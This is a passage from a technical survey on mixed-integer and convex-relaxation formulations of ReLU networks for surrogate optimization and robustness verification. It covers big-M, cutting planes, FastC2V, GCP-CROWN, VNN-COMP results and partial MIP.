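A ReLU neuron that sums four inputs, each between −1 and 1, shows how grouping inputs can tighten the relaxation. At x = (1, −1, 1, −1) the inputs cancel and the true output is 0, but big-M allows any output up to 2. If inputs 1 and 3 form one group and inputs 2 and 4 the other, the group totals are 2 and −2, the ends of their ranges. Let t₁ and t₂ be the parts of these totals that belong to the "on" case. Then t₁ ≤ 2z and t₂ ≤ −2z. These limits add up to 0, so the output cannot exceed its true value and the relaxation is exact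 at this point.

If inputs 1 and 2 are now in one group and inputs 3 and 4 in the other, both totals are 0, in the middle of their ranges, and each group allows t = 1 at z = 0.5. The output can again reach 2, so the two extra variables do not tighten the bound here.

The grouping therefore matters as much as the number of groups, and the user must choose it before knowing which points the relaxation will return. Cuts from the full family avoid this problem because the separation rule picks a new subset for each point. But a partition-based formulation is an ordinary list of constraints and needs no callback. Fang and Serra describe such formulations as "manageably larger, but moderately stronger" than big-M.

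### Why big-M remains common

Most users still choose big-M. Lastruccio and colleagues call it the most widely used encoding, although their source for this is from 2019. They used it through OMLT, an open-source package that translates trained networks into optimization models. Tsay (2026) writes in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* that big-M "remains popular given its simplicity". Fang and Serra teach an equivalent version with one extra variable per neuron, as well as indicator constraints, which impose "if z = 0, then y ≤ 0" directly and leave the constants to the solver. They also list seven tools that generate the constraints automatically, including OMLT, Gurobi Machine Learning and PySCIPOpt-ML.

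Simplicity matters because MIP solvers typically require an explicit, finite list of inequalities (Anderson et al., 2020). Big-M provides four per neuron, which any MIP solver can accept, while the full family requires a callback written for a particular solver.

Fang and Serra compare formulations of ReLU networks with those of the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. That problem has a compact formulation with a weak relaxation and an exponentially large one that solvers handle much faster. They write that big-M corresponds to the compact formulation and that the larger one has no practical counterpart yet for ReLU networks. The family of Anderson and colleagues seems a natural candidate, since it is also exponentially large and easy to separate, but Fang and Serra mention it only as a source of cuts.

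None of these three works from 2026 compares the cuts with big-M. Tsay used Gurobi 13.0.1, six major versions after the one in the 2019 experiments, but ran only big-M on it. The sevenfold speedup from 2019 is therefore weak evidence about current solvers, whose own cuts may have improved. The cuts might also help less in deep surrogates. When interval arithmetic gives bounds 10¹⁰ apart, much of big-M's weakness comes from the bounds, and the original cuts use those same bounds.

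### Changing the network instead

Much recent work makes the network easier to optimize over without changing the encoding. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons after training, usually with further training to recover accuracy. Removing a neuron eliminates its binary variable. Setting a weight to zero can also tighten the bounds, and Lastruccio and colleagues prove that it never widens the intervals from interval arithmetic if the other weights stay the same. Retraining could undo this, but in their experiments the bounds still narrowed.

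They trained more than 1,000 networks with roughly 10,000 to 200,000 parameters and gave the solver two hours for each. Pruning made the optimization 10 to 10,000 times faster, with similar trends for Gurobi and the open-source solver HiGHS. The solver ran out of time on the unpruned networks with 200,000 parameters. Removing 60% of their neurons made them solvable if the training had already encouraged whole neurons to vanish. Without such training, solving them required removing 80% of the neurons or 99% of the individual weights.

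The effect of pruning on accuracy varied widely. For the chemical plant, sufficiently pruned networks solved within seconds, and their average error mostly stayed below 1%. On a test function, removing 99% of the weights from a small, deep network raised the error by up to 70 percentage points. Fang and Serra found that pruning can even make large networks more accurate. Among networks with two layers of 500 to 1,000 neurons, the most accurate network of each size had lost 80% or 90% of its weights.

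Tsay acts earlier, by adding penalties to the training loss. One penalty grows with the distance between each neuron's bounds, and another with the gap between the network's output and the LP relaxation's bound at selected training points. The table shows the results at the weakest penalty setting for a two-input test function and a network with five layers of 25 neurons.

| Training | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Solution time |
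|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 125 | 778 | over 1,800 s |
| Penalty on bound widths | 99 | 8.54 | 470 s |
| Penalty on relaxation gap | 125 | 0.02 | 592 s |
| Both penalties | 100 | 0.00 | 2.5 s |

The gap penalty produced an almost perfect relaxation, but the solver still took ten minutes because every neuron remained unstable and the solver had to branch on many of them. The width penalty stabilized a fifth of the neurons but left a larger gap. The solver was fast only when both penalties were used. With both, training took about ten times as long, and test error was about 11% lower on average over three test functions. Stronger penalties made the problems even easier to solve, but the error rose sharply.

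These methods suit surrogates, whose designers are free to choose the network. In verification, they help only if the new network is the one deployed, because a proof about a pruned or retrained network does not apply to the original. For decision problems, Lastruccio and colleagues describe optimizing over the pruned network and then evaluating the solution in the original one. This gives a usable input but not a dual bound for the original network.

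Gradient-based and other local searches have the same limitation, but they work directly on the original network and can handle sizes at which a MIP solver makes no progress. According to Fang and Serra, thorough local searches do best on networks with few inputs, while methods that move quickly from one solution to the next do better on large networks.

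## What later verifiers took from the formulation

Many verifiers compute only a dual bound instead of solving the MIP. An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" if this bound is too weak to prove the property. A complete verifier decides every instance given enough time, usually by computing such bounds inside branch and bound. Both kinds use a relaxation to compute the bound, and in 2019 this was usually the triangle relaxation or a looser one.

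### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, put these verifiers into a common framework. Each replaces a ReLU with upper and lower limits that depend only on the neuron's weighted sum f(x), and the triangle gives the tightest such limits. Some methods solve the resulting linear program directly, while others work on its dual, where the unknowns are the multipliers of the constraints. Salman and colleagues proved that the best possible bound is the same either way and called it a convex relaxation barrier.

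Computing the best bounds the convex relaxation barrier allows took more than 22 CPU-years, for networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A verifier proves a radius within which an image has no adversarial example, while an attack finds a radius at which it has one. The attack's radius was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the proven one. Solving the relaxation to optimality improved only slightly on a faster approximate method by Wong and Kolter, so a better algorithm for the same relaxation could add little.

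The inequalities of Anderson and colleagues fall outside this framework, as Salman and colleagues note, because they bound a neuron's output in terms of its individual inputs. The inequality y ≤ 0.5·x2 tightened the relaxation of x1 + x2 − 1.5 on the unit square in this way.

### The hull without the binary variable

A verifier that never branches does not need the binary variable z of the ideal formulation. It is also unclear how to use z in standard bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer without an LP solver. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes the same convex hull using only x and y.

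As before, Ľ_i is the end of input i's interval that makes w_i·x_i smallest, and Ǔ_i is the other end. Let ℓ(I) be the value of f at the corner of the box where the inputs in I are at Ľ and all others are at Ǔ. This value is largest when I is empty, and it falls as inputs join I. Each inequality belongs to a pair (I, h) with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0, so h is the input that turns the neuron off when it joins the set. The inequality is

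y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} w_i(x_i − Ľ_i) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − Ľ_h)/(Ǔ_h − Ľ_h).

Together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ f(x) and the box, these inequalities describe the convex hull of an unstable neuron exactly. For f(x) = x1 + x2 − 1.5, ℓ(∅) = 0.5 and moving either input to 0 makes f negative, so the only pairs are (∅, 1) and (∅, 2). They give y ≤ 0.5·x1 and y ≤ 0.5·x2.

With a third input, f(x) = x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5 stays positive when one input drops to 0 and turns negative when a second one does. Each set I contains one input and h is one of the other two, so there are six pairs (I, h). A neuron with d nonzero weights has at least d pairs, but the number can grow exponentially with d.

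Separation again avoids listing all the inequalities. Given a point, the procedure sorts the inputs by how far each lies from Ľ_i towards Ǔ_i, as a fraction of its interval. It adds them to I in that order, smallest fraction first, and stops at the first input that would make ℓ negative, which becomes h. At (1, 0.5, 0), the third input joins I, and adding the second would make ℓ negative, so the procedure returns y ≤ x3 + 0.5·x2 = 0.25. The triangle allows 0.75 there. The limit of 0.25 is exact for the hull, because the point lies halfway between (1, 1, 0), where the neuron outputs 0.5, and (1, 0, 0), where it outputs 0.

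Sorting takes time proportional to n·log n for n inputs, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that linear time is enough. The advantage of the new description is that each inequality is a linear upper bound on a neuron in terms of the previous layer, which bound propagation requires. The description is no tighter than the LP relaxation of the ideal formulation.

### FastC2V and OptC2V

Bound propagation gives every neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. To find an upper limit on the output, it works backwards through the network and replaces each neuron with its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and with its lower bound if it is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and its maximum over a box is easy to compute.

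In the one-neuron run, the score difference is y − 0.6·x2 − 0.1, and its true maximum is −0.1. The triangle's upper bound on the neuron is y ≤ 0.25·x1 + 0.25·x2. Substituting this bound in the first backward pass gives 0.25·x1 − 0.35·x2 − 0.1, which reaches 0.15 at (1, 0), so it doesn't prove that the difference is always negative. FastC2V, the first of two algorithms by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, then runs a forward pass to recover the value of y at that point, 0.25. The separation rule finds that this value violates y ≤ 0.5·x2, and FastC2V replaces the old upper bound with this inequality. The second backward pass gives −0.1·x2 − 0.1, which never exceeds −0.1, and this completes the proof without an LP solver.

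A swap can also make the bound worse. The expression y − 0.2·x1 − 0.3·x2 has a true maximum of 0, and the triangle gives a bound of 0.05, again at (1, 0). Swapping in y ≤ 0.5·x2 raises the bound to 0.2, because the new inequality is looser than the old one at (0, 1). FastC2V keeps the best bound from all its passes, so it would return 0.05.

The second algorithm, OptC2V, solves linear programs, keeping the triangle and adding violated inequalities as cuts. In this example, the triangle and y ≤ 0.5·x2 together give the exact maximum of 0.

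Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both algorithms on seven image classifiers, using the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 test images. The table shows two of the digit classifiers. 6x100 is a fully connected network that had no special training, and ConvBig is a convolutional network trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify. DeepPoly is a bound propagation method and the starting point for FastC2V.

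| Method | Verified, 6x100 | Time per image | Verified, ConvBig | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 s | 652 | 7.4 s |
| Triangle LP | 201 | 50.5 s | 743 | 24.9 s |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 s | 691 | 16.3 s |
| OptC2V | 429 | 136.7 s | 771 | 102.0 s |
| kPoly | 441 | – | 736 | – |
| No attack found | 842 | – | 831 | – |

On 6x100, FastC2V verified 39% more images than the triangle LP in about a sixth of the time, which puts it past the barrier. The time difference was even greater on the largest fully connected network, where FastC2V took 57 seconds per image and the triangle LP took 2,825. FastC2V fell behind the triangle LP on only one of the seven networks, ConvBig, probably because it uses only two inequalities per neuron at a time. De Palma and colleagues point out that this can make it looser than the triangle.

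The multi-neuron method kPoly gets past the barrier differently, by relaxing several ReLUs in the same layer jointly. OptC2V verified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks, although the kPoly results come from an earlier paper. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since they tighten different parts of the relaxation.

The best result on 6x100 covers only about half of the 842 images that might be robust, though the attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of them.

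### Solving the relaxation on GPUs

OptC2V took almost an hour per image on the largest fully connected network, and the plain LP took nearly as long. De Palma and colleagues replaced the LP solver with two dual algorithms that run on a GPU. They kept the variable z and added the tighter pre-activation bounds that the original family lacks.

Any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, so an algorithm can improve them step by step and stop at any time. For fixed multipliers, the bound is easy to compute because each variable contributes separately and its best value is at one end of its interval. A GPU can find these values for a whole layer at once. The obstacle is that each of a neuron's 2^η inequalities has its own multiplier.

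The first algorithm, Active Set, starts with the multipliers for big-M and keeps all others at zero. After a fixed number of steps, it applies Anderson and colleagues' separation rule to the current point and adds the multipliers of the most violated inequalities. In the experiments on single bounds, it added at most seven inequalities per neuron.

Saddle Point, the second algorithm, can use the whole family of inequalities with memory that grows only linearly with the size of the network. The multipliers affect the bound only through a few sums per neuron, so the algorithm stores only those sums. At each step, the same separation rule selects one inequality per neuron to update. However, Saddle Point has to cap the size of the multipliers, and a cap that is too low weakens the bound.

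On a CIFAR-10 network, Active Set gave tighter average bounds than Gurobi with one cut per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. It was still faster, with tighter bounds, when De Palma and colleagues ran it on a CPU, so the GPU doesn't explain the whole advantage.

They then used these bounds in branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 true robustness properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table shows the results for the smallest network, which has 3,172 ReLUs.

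| Method | Mean time | Mean subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi MIP with single-neuron cuts | 3,228 s | 226 | 82% |
| Branch and bound, Gurobi bounds with one cut per neuron | 949 s | 1,572 | 15% |
| Branch and bound, dual big-M bounds | 827 s | 68,582 | 19% |
| Branch and bound, Active Set bounds | 422 s | 9,472 | 7% |

The first row shows the method that did so well on small digit classifiers in 2019. On the two larger networks, it timed out on 64% and 91% of the properties, while Active Set timed out on 3% and 2%. The relaxation was still useful for networks of this size, but a general MIP solver was too slow to exploit it.

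Tighter bounds did not always save time. The mean time on the smallest network fell from 415 seconds with 100 steps per bound to 360 seconds with 600 steps, then rose to 463 seconds with 1,650 steps. These runs used the faster big-M bound on easy subproblems and switched to Active Set only when the expected reduction in subproblems outweighed the extra time needed to compute each bound.

### Cuts from any layer

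FastC2V, OptC2V, Active Set and Saddle Point all use Anderson and colleagues' relaxation directly. The next advance was based on the broader idea of strengthening fast verifiers with cuts, but its cuts came from a different source.

By 2022, the leading complete verifiers combined branch and bound with bound propagation on GPUs. One of them, α,β-CROWN, improves its bounds by gradient ascent on the slopes of the neurons' lower bounds and the multipliers of the branching constraints. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed that such verifiers timed out on some instances that a MIP solver could finish quickly, sometimes without branching. They attributed this to the solver's cuts.

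Their method, GCP-CROWN, lets bound propagation use any linear cut, including cuts that contain binary variables or connect neurons in different layers. Each cut gets a nonnegative multiplier, and its scaled coefficients enter the backward pass. In the one-neuron run, take the cut y ≤ x2 − 0.5z with a multiplier of 0.5. Adding 0.5·(x2 − 0.5z − y), which is never negative at a true solution, turns the score difference into

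0.5y − 0.1·x2 − 0.25z − 0.1.

Since y ≤ 0.5z, the terms in y and z add up to at most zero, and the bound is −0.1. GCP-CROWN finds good multipliers by gradient ascent. If they are all zero, it reduces to the earlier method without cuts.

The cuts come from CPLEX, a general MIP solver. Zhang and colleagues turn off its branching and let it generate cuts for the whole problem on the CPU while the GPU runs branch and bound. The verifier works on the easiest subproblems first, so that CPLEX has time to find stronger cuts before the verifier reaches the hard ones.

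The main tests of GCP-CROWN used benchmarks from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. The first, oval20, has 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, and GCP-CROWN solved all 300 in three to four seconds on average. Without cuts, the same verifier timed out on 3%, 2% and 0% of the properties of the three networks. On the harder oval21, GCP-CROWN verified 23 of at most 27 true properties, compared with 15 for a MIP solver with tight pre-activation bounds and 11 for the best tools in the 2021 competition. (The paper's text gives 22 for GCP-CROWN, but the reported timeout rate fits 23.)

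Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier relaxations, including the single-neuron family, are "not general enough" because they cover only neurons in one layer or two adjacent layers. Single-neuron inequalities alone cannot remove some errors, as the earlier example of two cancelling neurons showed. But the experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from cuts across layers, because they did not test GCP-CROWN with the single-neuron inequalities added. GCP-CROWN could use these inequalities, since they are linear in y, z and the previous layer's outputs.

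MN-BaB, which uses multi-neuron relaxations inside branch and bound, verified 10 properties on oval21. In the 2022 competition, with a new sample of 30 properties, it verified 19, while α,β-CROWN with GCP-CROWN verified 25.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, held in Lisbon. The organizers run all tools on the same kind of cloud hardware, with parameters that the tools' developers choose. α,β-CROWN, which won every edition from 2021 to 2025, still has bound propagation with branch and bound at its core, with cuts added.

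Most verifiers compute pre-activation bounds once, because recomputing them for every subproblem takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens them during the search by using the constraints that branching creates to shrink the input box. For example, if both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the neuron x1 + x2 − 1.5 is on, both inputs must be at least 0.5, and the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds over the smaller box. In one network this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while full recomputation took 10 seconds. A slower variant applies the constraints directly to the bounds of selected neurons.

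The table gives the number of properties verified on three benchmarks. BICCOS is a newer cutting-plane method for the same verifier, and CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are image datasets with more classes than CIFAR-10.

| Benchmark | No cuts | MIP solver cuts | BICCOS | BICCOS and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | not reported | 121 | 131 | 168 |
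| TinyImageNet | 135 | not reported | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts helped most on the small networks of oval22. On the two larger benchmarks, BICCOS added only two or three verified properties, and clipping added more. Clipping also works for networks with activation functions other than ReLU. On a vision transformer benchmark, it raised the share of verified properties from 59% to 61% without cuts.

MIP solvers are still used on instances where branch and bound stalls. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, argue that VNN-COMP has favoured fairly easy instances, and they tested networks that had mostly not been trained for verification. On a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN verified 33% of the images with a limit of 10 seconds and 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds, which still left half of the images undecided. A full MIP also verified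 40% with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

Liao and colleagues' alternative, partial MIP, gives binary variables to only a few ReLUs and relaxes the rest. It works through the network layer by layer and solves a small MIP for each neuron's bounds, with up to about 50 binary variables in the fully connected networks. To choose the ReLUs, it solves one linear program and then estimates, for each relaxed ReLU, how much the neuron's bound would improve if that ReLU had to take its true value. They prove that this estimate is never too low, so a ReLU with an estimate of zero can safely stay relaxed.

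α,β-CROWN runs first for 10 or 30 seconds, and partial MIP then runs only on the images it leaves undecided. On the 500-ReLU network, this reduced the undecided share from 50% to 13% and took 46 seconds per image on average. On a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs and more than two million parameters, the share fell from 20% to 11%, and the average time was 417 seconds.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Liao and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on a network with 107,496 ReLUs that had been trained to be easy to verify. The verifier decided every image, in two seconds on average, though the network classified only 29% of the images correctly.

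Partial MIP uses the big-M encoding for every unstable ReLU, so those whose binary variables are relaxed get only the triangle relaxation. The single-neuron cuts could tighten the relaxation of those neurons, but Liao and colleagues did not try them.
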